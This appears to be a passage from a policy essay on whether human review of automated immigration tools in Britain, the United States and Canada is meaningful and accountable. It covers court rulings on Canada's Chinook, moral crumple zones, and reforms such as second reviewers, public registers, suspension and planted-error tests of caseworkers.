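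The disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. A contract for IPIC's development describes the software as recommending "interventions", which the contract defines as tasks that help remove someone from the country. IPIC does not grant or refuse anyone permission to stay. Like the visa streaming tool, it can therefore affect people without deciding their cases.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International made a formal complaint to the ICO about both tools (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). It argues, among other things, that human review is so limited in some cases that the decisions may be solely automated and therefore unlawful. It wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with these tools, or at least to make them comply with the law. The ICO is investigating, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates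 lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

The regulator has acted on the group's concerns before. In March 2024 the ICO (2024) issued an enforcement notice and a warning to the Home Office for not properly assessing the privacy risks of a pilot scheme that placed GPS tags on up to 600 migrants.

### When more discretion means more detention

ICE officials' freedom to depart from their software's recommendations mostly harmed detainees before June 2017, although campaigners often want officials to have more of that freedom. In May of that year, officials kept in detention well over half of the people the tool recommended for release. Those people would have gone free if officials had been obliged to follow the tool. A month later, the same obligation would have removed one of the few remaining routes to release.

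The effect of requiring officers to explain their disagreement also changed. Under the Obama administration, the designers hoped the tool would nudge officers towards detaining fewer people. An officer who wanted to detain someone against a release recommendation had to explain why in writing, which gave low-risk people some protection. ICE kept the procedure after June 2017, but officers now had to write an explanation to release someone the tool had recommended detaining.

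Making one decision take more work than the other is therefore not always unfair to the person concerned. Requiring a reason before detaining someone, but not before releasing him, could be justified by how much he stands to lose. IPIC does the reverse, because it recommends enforcement and prompts caseworkers for an explanation only when they decline to pursue it.

Over several years, officials and software can influence each other. ICE officials' overrides led managers to make the tool stricter, and the later version led officials to release fewer people. IPIC's designers can similarly use caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations to revise its rules. This feedback could make the software more lenient if caseworkers report that it keeps recommending action against people with valid asylum claims. But if a caseworker accepts such a recommendation without noticing the claim, the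 designers get no warning and may assume the rule works.

This makes it harder to say who is checking whom, but the official and the system are still distinct, because ICE's records show when managers rewrote the algorithm and how officials responded. Somebody at ICE approved the June 2017 change, which affected far more people than any one officer's override.

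## Who has to answer for the decision

The fifth condition behind the official claim is that the person who makes the decision, or her employer, must answer to someone for it. An official can read the whole file, disagree with the software and have the power to act on her own view, yet never have to explain herself to anyone. Courts and regulators rarely look at a single visa refusal unless somebody brings it to them, so accountability depends a good deal on what a refused applicant can find out.

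### What a refused applicant can learn

Suppose Tomás Quispe, a dentist from Lima, applies for a visa to visit his daughter in Calgary. His bank statements show a large deposit, and he encloses a letter explaining that it came from selling his car. A triage tool sorts his application. An officer then views it in Chinook, the spreadsheet program that condenses files, and refuses it because his finances do not support the purpose of his trip.

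Quispe should know beforehand that software will be involved. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making*, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires agencies to give notice when an automated system will make or assist a decision, and to explain afterwards how and why they reached it. The Directive is a policy and does not bind the courts, though a judge may take a breach into account. In practice, applicants rarely learn how their files moved through the system, according to lawyers who spoke to Jagannathan for *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. In Britain, the Home Office does not specifically tell asylum seekers about its AI tools either.

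Quispe may not learn from the refusal what the officer made of his letter. Cassandra Fultz, who works for an immigration firm, told Jagannathan that she routinely sees refusals in which the only explanation is that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay".

To learn more, he must ask for the officer's notes. Canadian courts treat these as part of her reasons, but the immigration department does not have to send them with the refusal. The notes may record that the officer used Chinook, and whether the file carried a "risk indicator", a warning based on trends the department has detected. They don't show what was on her screen. Triage is even harder to trace. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that the records contain no simple note showing whether triage played a role, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge how it classified them.

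The officer who signed the refusal may be unable to tell Quispe why his application waited for months either. According to the department's impact assessment of its visitor visa triage tool, which Das and colleagues analysed, officers do not know the sorting rules or receive the tool's analysis. This protects their independence, because they cannot defer to a rating they never see, but it also limits what they can explain to applicants.

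He can ask the department to reconsider. If it declines, his only other option is usually the Federal Court, which must first give him permission to bring the case.

In some countries, he could also complain to a data protection regulator. A regulator can often demand documents that an applicant cannot get, but it does not normally decide who receives a visa. *Climbing a wall*, a study of legal challenges to automated systems in migration and asylum, found that even campaign organisations may need outside technologists and data protection lawyers, and that barriers to bringing a challenge can stop them before they reach a court. Few people refused a visa for a family visit could put together a complaint like Privacy International's about IPIC.

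### The Haghshenas ruling

The leading Canadian case on these tools is the Federal Court's *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted a work permit so that he could start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused it. The officer considered the business plan speculative, because it projected large profits in the first year without evidence of any clients, and doubted that Haghshenas would leave Canada.

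Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had helped produce the decision. He also argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input and how this affected results.

Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case. He agreed that AI had assembled some of the input, but held that its use was irrelevant because the evidence was that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. The court's job was to decide whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable, and it could do that from the decision and the record. He reasoned that making the result depend on the use of AI would "elevate process over substance".

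This follows from how Canadian courts review officials' decisions. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a judge asks whether a decision is justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the law and the facts, and does not reweigh the evidence. Brown also held that officials owe visa applicants only a low level of procedural fairness, partly because applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

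The argument has some force. If an officer refuses Quispe for a bad reason, he should win whether the reason came from a spreadsheet or from her own prejudice. If her reason is good, he has little basis for complaining that she read his file in columns. But Brown's first ground settles only who made the decision, and Haghshenas also asked how it was made. An officer makes the decision in this sense whether she copies a recommendation or thinks for an hour.

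According to Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, the court also received no briefing on how Chinook works, and the government did not rebut what Haghshenas said about it. Brown therefore accepted that Chinook involved AI, which the department denies. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, think the ruling shows only that a general objection to Chinook is not enough, and that an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error.

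### What later rulings demand

Later judges have demanded more of officers but have scrutinized the software little more than before. In *Raja*, also from 2023, the court rejected a challenge because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything. In *Safarian*, decided soon afterwards, the officer's notes consisted largely of stock sentences that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Sébastien Grammond said that stock sentences were acceptable as long as they satisfied him that the officer had thought about the facts. These did not, so he set the refusal aside.

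Grammond went slightly further in the Federal Court's judgment in *Khosravi*, another study permit case in which the officer had missed the point of the application. He did not know whether Chinook had caused the error, but he warned that if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision" of an application, the decision may well be unreasonable.

The fullest treatment is in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it. She wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada so that she could run one successfully. The officer refused her application, writing that the course did not seem a logical progression. Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer hadn't explained why her detailed account of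 her plans was unconvincing.

Mehrara had also asked for what Chinook showed the officer, including the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet. The department could not have supplied all of it, because it deletes this material daily. To explain the technology, her lawyers filed a 1,105-page affidavit by Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies these tools. Battista used the affidavit as background but gave no weight to the many passages he considered argument.

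The judge decided that the court did not need the missing material, because he could compare the officer's reasons with the evidence and see that they did not fit. Working notes might show what an officer was thinking, but he considered her thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", because a court reviews the reasons she finally gives. He also refused to drop the legal presumption that officers have considered all the evidence before them. He said an applicant can rebut it by showing that the reasons ignore something important.

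Battista criticised the daily deletion but did not order the department to stop. He wrote that the deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly when a file contains risk indicators, and that the duty to justify public power would be hollow if nobody had a basic understanding of how officials exercise it.

An applicant is entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology unless the reasons for the decision suggest that a tool led the officer into error, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the ruling. In a later case, the court again dismissed concerns about Chinook as speculation because the applicant lacked "clear evidence", as Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, points out that applicants have to prove how the technology affected their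 cases but often cannot get the information they need to do so.

### Errors that a court can see

Whether this matters to Quispe depends on what went wrong. Perhaps the officer never saw his letter about the car because the spreadsheet left it out. If she then writes that he has not explained the deposit, a judge can compare her reasons with the letter and set the refusal aside, even without knowing that Chinook exists.

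But suppose a risk indicator made the officer suspicious, and she wrote that his ties to Peru were too weak to ensure his return. That may be a defensible reading of his file, though another officer who hadn't seen the warning might have reached the opposite one. The judge will not weigh the evidence again, so the refusal stands even if the warning was groundless. A judge who saw the warning could at least ask whether it had any basis. If the triage tool only delayed his application until after his grandchild was born, he may not have been given any reasons that he could challenge.

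Two cases from 2026 show how well courts and applicants can deal with a mistake that is in writing. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that on 3 November the Federal Court set aside a tribunal's decision to remove a man's refugee status. The tribunal had quoted a Federal Court ruling that does not exist. The judge called the quotation's origin "completely unclear" and did not need to determine it. Nobody argued that AI was involved, and the man's lawyer suspects carelessness. The case shows Brown's approach at its best, because the decision was unsound wherever the quotation came from.

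In February the immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at a Canadian university, saying her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. The duties listed in the refusal letter were not hers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Jagannathan cites a Toronto Star report that an AI-assisted review had invented an applicant's duties, although the department says officers may not use generative AI to decide applications. Adé could recognise the error because the letter listed the duties. If it had said only that her experience was insufficient, she would have had much less evidence of a mistake.

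Winning in court does not get Quispe a visa. Usually, a different officer then decides the application again, probably with the same tools. Many applicants never get a judgment. Prehar writes that lawyers settled many of the early disputes over Chinook before a hearing. A settlement can give the applicant a new decision without anyone having to explain the first one.

Applicants are at least using the Federal Court, which received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. Some lawyers blame hurried decisions made with automated tools for the increase. The department says several factors are responsible and technology is not to blame. The totals aren't enough to determine who is right, because they don't show how many more people applied, how many the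 department refused or how many of the new cases succeeded.

### A right to an explanation, and a fuller file

European data protection law can give people a more direct way to find out how software assessed them. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU case usually known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria, began when a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a contract. She wanted to know how the firm had reached the assessment.

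The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the automated decision (Court of Justice of the EU, *Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The firm had to tell her which of her personal data it had used and how. Neither a formula nor a technical account of every step would be enough. The firm also could not refuse outright by claiming a trade secret. According to a summary by datenrecht.ch, a regulator or court must weigh the secret against the person's right in each case.

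An explanation of this kind would help Quispe. He could learn, for example, that the software had counted his deposit as unexplained income, and could point to his letter. But even if he had applied to a European country, he would not normally have a right to an explanation, because an official refused him. He would have that right if the official had drawn strongly on a score, as in SCHUFA.

In Verfassungsblog's *Rethinking the Notion of the File* (2025), the legal scholar Herwig Hofmann argues that accountability and human oversight both rely on proper documentation of the steps that led to a decision and the information processed along the way. His remedy is to include the automated steps in the file that a person may inspect, whether or not an official took part in the decision. Quispe's file would contain the triage result, any risk indicator and the columns that the officer saw, even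 if she thought they had not influenced her.

Battista's ruling raises the concern that judicial review would become unworkable if every passing thought an officer wrote down ended up before a judge. That is a reason to leave out the officer's private reminders, but what a program displayed to her is closer to a document that somebody placed on the file than to a thought.

Governments would object more strongly to revealing risk rules, because people could then tailor their applications to avoid triggering them. The European court's rulings in the credit and passenger-data cases suggest a compromise in which a judge can examine material that the applicant does not see. The department would still have to keep that material.

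### How applicants fill the gaps

Das and colleagues compared the Canadian government's account of visa triage with what applicants say about the process. For the government's account, they analysed the department's impact assessment and the National Research Council's review of the tool. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine require a long written answer.

For the applicants' side, they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration in September 2025. Software grouped most of the posts into 42 topics, which two of the researchers checked by hand. Three of the topics dealt specifically with visitor visas, and the researchers read those posts closely. They found three mismatches, which they call asymmetries:

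- Epistemic asymmetry means unequal access to the logic of decisions. The Research Council praised the triage model, a decision tree, for its transparency, and the department rejected more complex models because they would be harder to explain. Applicants got no such explanation and tried to work out the rules by comparing bank balances. One asked why C$1,500 had not been enough for a friend's four-hour stopover.
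- Jurisdictional asymmetry means that people encounter the same system from unequal positions. The department describes uniform rules, while applicants wonder whether their nationality, their visa office or an existing American visa changes how it treats them.
- Temporal-relational asymmetry concerns the effect of waiting on people's lives and families. The assessment rates the tool's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights as "little to no impact". On Reddit, a pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas was trying to get them to Canada before her baby arrived.

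The close reading covered only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, and the researchers acknowledge that Reddit users do not represent all applicants. The posts show that applicants have suspicions about nationality but do not establish whether they are right. The study also did not compare people whose applications went through triage with those whose applications did not, and a vague refusal letter would confuse its reader even if no software had processed the file.

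The epistemic asymmetry has the best support. The department has an explanation of its model while applicants have to guess how it sorts them, and this is true whether or not they guess correctly. Das and colleagues add that the guessing may also harm the department. Applicants who think they have found the hidden criteria may adjust or misstate their circumstances to fit them, which gives officers more to verify and could delay other applicants.

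### The moral crumple zone

When a decision is wrong, the person who signed it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the system but harms that person.

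One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off and the pilots lost control. Elish does not deny that they made mistakes, but she objects that accounts of the crash focused more on those mistakes than on how automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

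Like the pilots, a visa officer gets the blame if she misses a letter, even though other people chose what her screen shows and how many files she must finish. In *Mehrara*, the court sent the application to a different officer, as if the first officer were at fault. That may well have been true, but if the spreadsheet had hidden the evidence, replacing the officer would not fix the cause.

The comparison is weaker for legal liability. Haghshenas and Mehrara both sued the minister, and neither officer risked damages or prosecution. A caseworker's performance review or reputation may suffer, but the state answers in court, and the applicant usually bears the greatest loss.

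Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, made a related argument the same year in *Liable, but Not in Control?*. He uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include a person as a rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic process. The law tends to regulate either human decisions or machine decisions, so these systems can fall outside the rules for automation while the person remains liable for results she barely controls.

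Wagner's examples are self-driving cars, social media moderation and border searches based on airline booking data. The border search decisions count as human because a person reviews each match, although Wagner doubts how much agency that person has.

The later evidence does not support his description of every reviewer in that process. Staff in the passenger information units rejected most of the software's matches, so they were not simply approving its output. His description may better fit an officer in the arrivals hall, who receives a match that the unit has already approved and may know little about the criteria behind it.

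### The people who did not sign

In the imagined case, several people besides the signing officer made choices that affected Quispe. He can challenge some of these choices in his lawsuit much more easily than others.

| Choice | Who made it | Whether Quispe's court case reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To refuse his application | The visa officer | Yes, through her reasons |
| To leave explanatory letters out of the spreadsheet | The people who designed it | Only if the omission shows in her reasons |
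| To attach a warning to files like his | Staff who approve risk indicators | Possibly, if his file records one |
| To handle some applications more slowly | The team that built and configured the triage tool | Probably not |
| To delete what the officer saw | Managers in the department | A judge may criticise it, as Battista did |
| To buy or build such tools at all | Senior officials and ministers | No, this is mainly for Parliament and auditors |

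Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, an outsider struggles to say which of them is responsible. He suggests that a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, or each individual for her own part. Visa litigation holds the whole organisation to account, since the department must defend the refusal whoever caused it. This gives Quispe an opponent he can identify, but the department does not have to establish which of its people made the mistake.

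Individual accountability would suit the choices in the middle of the table. The person who left letters out of the spreadsheet affected thousands of applicants and could explain the omission. At present, lawyers mostly learn about such people's work by requesting documents. Tao and others have set up an organisation to monitor the tools, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. Administrative Law Matters recommends access requests and new legislation over further lawsuits, because courts are poorly suited to finding out how government technology works.

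### What a named decision-maker secures

Defenders of human decision-making can reply that an imperfect witness is better than none. In *Mehrara*, the officer swore an affidavit and the applicants' lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cross-examined her, which would be impossible with a spreadsheet. Ziaie Moayyed, who is sharply critical of the department, told Jagannathan that judicial review works only because a person has to look at the refusal and be able to justify it.

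Naming an officer keeps the department from shifting the decision onto a supplier. Under Canadian regulations, "an officer" shall issue a work permit if the applicant meets the conditions, so the power and the duty to use it properly stay with the state. A judge can also test the officer's written reasons.

These are real benefits, but not all of them depend on the officer, since a ministry could also answer in court for a refusal that software issued by itself. The officer can also explain what she considered and why, which is most valuable when she did consider the application. Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. In *Mehrara*, the government disputed a similar estimate, and Battista called the assumptions behind it untested.

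Under cross-examination, Mehrara's officer also testified that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. Battista took this as evidence that the indicators had played no part in the refusal, and the file did record that there were none. If a file did contain an indicator, an officer who knew as little could not explain it to the court. Someone from the unit that approved the indicator could, but that person's name does not appear on the refusal.

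## Ways to make human review accountable and to test it

A visa officer who cannot explain the warning on a file needs a different remedy from one who had no time to read it. Some reformers want to change how officials handle each case. Others want the agency to prove that its officials can catch the software's mistakes, or want it to stop using the software. Few of these proposals have supporting evidence from immigration offices, and most would slow decisions for people who are already waiting.

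### Changing how officials handle each case

Officials who follow a recommendation often leave no record of why. British caseworkers who use IPIC are asked for a reason only when they reject its recommendation. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI systems, tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, what they considered, and every override with the reasons for it. Caseworkers who have to explain why they accepted a recommendation may be more likely to check the file first.

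Helen Marsh, the imagined IPIC caseworker, may also paste in a stock sentence, as Canadian visa officers have done. Specific questions are harder to answer without looking at the file. If the form asked her which record showed that a man had no pending asylum claim, an auditor could check whether she had opened that record. This would add a minute or two to every case, including the many in which the software is right.

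A caseworker could also record her own view before the software shows its recommendation. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved people's work with algorithms. This approach is also consistent with the face-matching experiments.

The drawback is that she has to do the whole job herself first. That may be acceptable with a risk score, which was never meant to replace her reading. But the main benefit of a summary is that it saves her time, and she would lose that if she had to read Kamran Yousefi's entire transcript first. She could still use the summary to check whether her notes had missed anything.

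Both changes require reviewers to have enough time, and the ICO tells organisations to give them a manageable caseload. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that agencies should check whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure, and test whether people still notice failures after using a tool repeatedly. He reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A minimum time per file would be easy to evade, since a caseworker can leave a file open while she does something else. Lowering caseworkers' targets would probably work better, but the office would decide fewer cases.

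Green doubts that better design can fully solve the problem. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. He also sees a contradiction in telling officials to use a tool but not let it affect them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. The objection is weaker against the British asylum tools, because they can save caseworkers time even when they don't change the decision.

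### Adding a second reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric matches, but border and asylum authorities can use an exemption. How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can reject the output | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly overturned |
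| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 60% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 36% | 0.25% |
| A majority of three reviewers | 65% | 0.7% |

The legal scholar Johann Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, and that a rule meant to achieve this should add a third. In the example, a majority vote of three reviewers does better than one reviewer on both measures, while each two-reviewer version does better on one measure and worse on the other.

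Real reviewers would gain less, because colleagues in the same office tend to make the same mistakes. A second reviewer may also follow the first one's answer, so she should work without seeing it. An agency could limit the expense by using a second reviewer only before a refusal or detention, where a mistake harms the person most. It should not assume that a supervisor would be a suitable second reviewer. After ICE's tool stopped recommending release, supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

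### Making the agency prove that review works

Green proposes moving the burden from the official to the agency. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a public report and get approval from the public or a democratically accountable body.

The report would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, he asks how much discretion the decision requires and how far people can trust the algorithm. Trust depends on tests of its accuracy and fairness, openness about its code and data, and the stakes. When a decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it entirely to people. A tool that recommended asylum outcomes would almost certainly fall into this group, because nobody can measure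 its accuracy. A tool that finds country notes is easier to justify, since someone can check what it found.

The agency would then have to show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green proposes quick laboratory experiments with lay people to discover what goes wrong, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. In 2022 he found that no policy required such experiments before an agency adopted an algorithm. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how officials use it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

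For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology. American federal agencies could follow their usual procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version takes account of them.

Green wants the people who choose a system to answer for it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's proposal, he would have had to defend that record before his officers used the system.

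Democratic approval would protect migrants less than it protects the residents of Cambridge, because most people who apply for visas or asylum cannot vote where officials decide their cases. An elected government may well approve a harsh tool. ICE, for example, removed the release recommendation to carry out an elected president's order. A public process would at least have revealed the change and given people a chance to object.

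The scheme would also delay useful tools. It makes decisions by people alone the default, but people also make errors, as the borders inspectorate's figures on British asylum decisions showed.

Laux supports tests of human oversight where there is a workable benchmark, but warns that they can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is. His approach is "institutionalised distrust", an idea he takes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and fixed terms of office all allow for officials failing.

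Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI, including the auditors. An auditor who depends on an AI developer for repeat business may go easy on it, so he proposes rotating auditors. He would also have rival oversight bodies check one another, let affected people appeal, and publish the results of tests of human reviewers. His argument comes from political theory, and there is little direct evidence that these measures work for AI. Laux also accepts that his principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who is rotated regularly may never learn how an asylum office works.

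### Inspectors and public registers

Open Rights Group found that no independent audit of the Home Office's two asylum tools in live use was planned, and it wants the department to commission one. It also wants the department to ask the borders inspectorate to examine the tools. Inspectors can read files and question caseworkers, which applicants cannot do. But they usually cannot force an agency to act, and a recommendation from the American audit of ICE's risk tool is still listed as open.

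Britain already has a public register of government algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub, but Open Rights Group reported in October 2026 that neither asylum tool was on it. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the group has also called for an open register of government AI tools and a narrower definition of national security, which officials cite when refusing to release information.

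A register would cost little, and if one had listed the visa streaming tool, applicants could have known about it years before campaigners challenged it. Governments could register a tool without publishing its risk rules, which they can reasonably withhold to stop people evading them. A register would be less useful to Yousefi, because he would learn that software summarises interviews but not that his own summary omitted the police visit.

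### Suspending or banning the tools

Open Rights Group asks the Home Office to suspend both asylum tools and help the applicants they have affected. Its campaign is called "Ban AI in immigration decisions", but its written demands would allow AI in asylum decisions after proper consultation, if its use complied with the law and human rights principles.

Other campaigners want to stop a tool before it is introduced. The Home Office plans to use software from 2027 to estimate young asylum seekers' ages from their faces. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), the technology performed worse on certain groups, notably Africans, in the department's own tests. Human Rights Watch, Foxglove and 61 other groups have asked the Home Office to halt the plan.

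For now, the Home Office's guidance describes the estimate as advice to a human decision-maker. Human Rights Watch expects the advice to become authoritative over time, and compares this to the London police's use of face recognition, which grew from a trial into routine surveillance. This is a prediction, but it gives a reason to object to the estimates even if the first officials to use them are careful.

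Green adds that better review cannot repair a tool whose purpose is unjust. If officials corrected every error in a system that violated people's rights, critics would find it harder to argue that the agency should not use it at all.

The main argument against suspension is that it causes delay. At the end of 2024, 90,686 British asylum cases were awaiting an initial decision, and most applicants waited at least six months, according to Context. The queue has since shrunk considerably, but people who will eventually get refugee status still spend months waiting in it.

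In the Home Office pilots, the two tools together saved about an hour per case, if their savings add up. If the tools were suspended, deciding 50,000 cases would take roughly 50,000 more hours, or a year's work for about 31 caseworkers at 1,600 hours each. The department would also have to recruit and train these caseworkers, who tend to leave quickly. Even so, this is a modest burden if the tools are causing serious mistakes.

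Mistakes cause delays too. If a faulty summary leads to a wrong refusal, the applicant may appeal and have to wait again. Eastern Eye reported a record backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals in 2026.

An agency can suspend a tool and still process applications. Financial Express' *UK suspends digital visa processing tool amid allegations of racism* reports that when the Home Office withdrew its visa streaming tool in August 2020, it planned to sort most applications by attributes such as previous travel, not nationality, until it had redesigned the process. This substitute was imperfect because people from richer countries are likely to have travelled more.

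A complete ban would also rule out software that steers officials away from common errors, a use that some researchers in the Verfassungsblog symposium would accept. It might also push caseworkers towards public chatbots, which inspectors have already found some caseworkers misusing.

Of the two British tools, the summary tool is the stronger candidate for suspension. It saves less time, and Open Rights Group found that specialists who checked live summaries recorded a higher error rate than the pilot did. The Home Office could also withdraw the tool from a randomly chosen half of its asylum units and compare how often caseworkers in each half miss important facts, though it would need a way to count the missed facts.

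### A test with planted errors

An agency can find out whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them files in which it already knows the errors. The test could work like this:

1. Testers create realistic files about invented people. Some contain an error that anyone can verify, such as a match to someone with a different date of birth or a summary that omits a police visit. In others, the software's output is correct.
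2. They decide in advance what counts as catching an error. In a file like Yousefi's, the caseworker would have to record the police visit. Granting the claim for some other reason would not count.
3. They place the files in the ordinary queue, with the usual targets, and remove each one before it can lead to a letter or an entry in a live database.
4. They count the errors that caseworkers catch and the correct outputs that they wrongly reject.

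Testers should never plant an error in a live claim. If they failed to remove it in time, the applicant could lose protection. Even if they corrected it, the caseworker might remain suspicious of an honest applicant.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The office could be missing most errors or only one in five. If they catch 120 of 200, the estimate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Both intervals assume that the results are independent. If 20 caseworkers review ten files each, and a few careless ones account for most of the misses, the real uncertainty is greater.

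Because the test includes files with correct outputs, a caseworker cannot pass it by rejecting everything. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs but also reject 10 of 200 correct ones, or 5%. Under the earlier error formula, their review reduces total errors only if the software is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time.

To find out whether a summary tool helps, testers would give the same files to caseworkers who use the tool and to others who have only the transcript. Detecting a small difference takes many files. If the caseworkers with the tool noticed the crucial fact in 120 of 200 files and the others noticed it in 110, the tool's true effect could be anything from about 5 percentage points worse to 15 points better.

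Airports have long used a similar test for baggage screeners. The X-ray system occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she has spotted it. If she has, she examines the bag again without the picture. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years.

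Screeners who found more of the planted images were also better at finding real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through in almost 1,200 covert tests. But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so the images made detection look better than it was. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise the ones they see repeatedly. Asylum testers would face the same problem if they reused a file until staff recognised it. Buser and colleagues also could not measure false alarms from the airport data, which is another reason to include correct outputs in an asylum test.

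About 100 planted images per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly, if the images were sufficiently difficult. Buser and colleagues recommend greater reliability when a result has consequences for the screener, which took an average of 214 images. Airports can test with that many because each image takes little time to inspect. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers who had a summary spent roughly 49 minutes reviewing each transcript, so 100 files would take one caseworker about 82 hours. Planted files are therefore practical for assessing an asylum office or a tool, but poorly suited to ranking individual caseworkers.

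An immigration department's own regulator, the ICO, already suggests something similar to a planted-error test. One option it gives organisations is a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which they supply deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. It also expects them to document their sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate.

### The other records an auditor needs

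A planted-error test covers only mistakes with a known answer. It cannot show whether a caseworker judged the danger in Iran correctly, or whether she treats real applicants as she treats invented ones. An auditor would also need records of live cases:

- Override rates by nationality, sex and other relevant groups, and by direction. An overall rate of 10% could hide an office that often overrules recommendations to release people and hardly ever overrules recommendations to detain them.
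- Time spent on each case, together with a record of which documents the official opened. A long time does not prove that she read carefully, but two minutes on a fifty-page transcript proves that she didn't.
- Every change to the tool, with its date. Hausman could measure the effect of ICE's 2017 change because he knew the day on which it happened.
- Outcomes on appeal, linked to what the software produced. These reveal some wrong refusals, but miss people who never appealed and almost all wrongful grants.

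Logs do not record why officials acted as they did. Wilson and colleagues propose observing people who check AI systems at work and surveying them about how often they override the systems. Observers might find, for instance, that caseworkers accept a recommendation first and look for a reason afterwards.

British ministers have so far published little of this. The error rates that the minister Alex Norris gave Parliament in April 2026 came only from the pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. Specialists screened the pilot's summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the Home Office learned how often the summary tool failed a specialist's check, but not how often a caseworker would have noticed the errors.

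Researchers elsewhere have tested passport staff on faces with known answers, so the method is feasible for border work. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, which could count how many faulty summaries caseworkers catch when no specialist has checked the summaries first.
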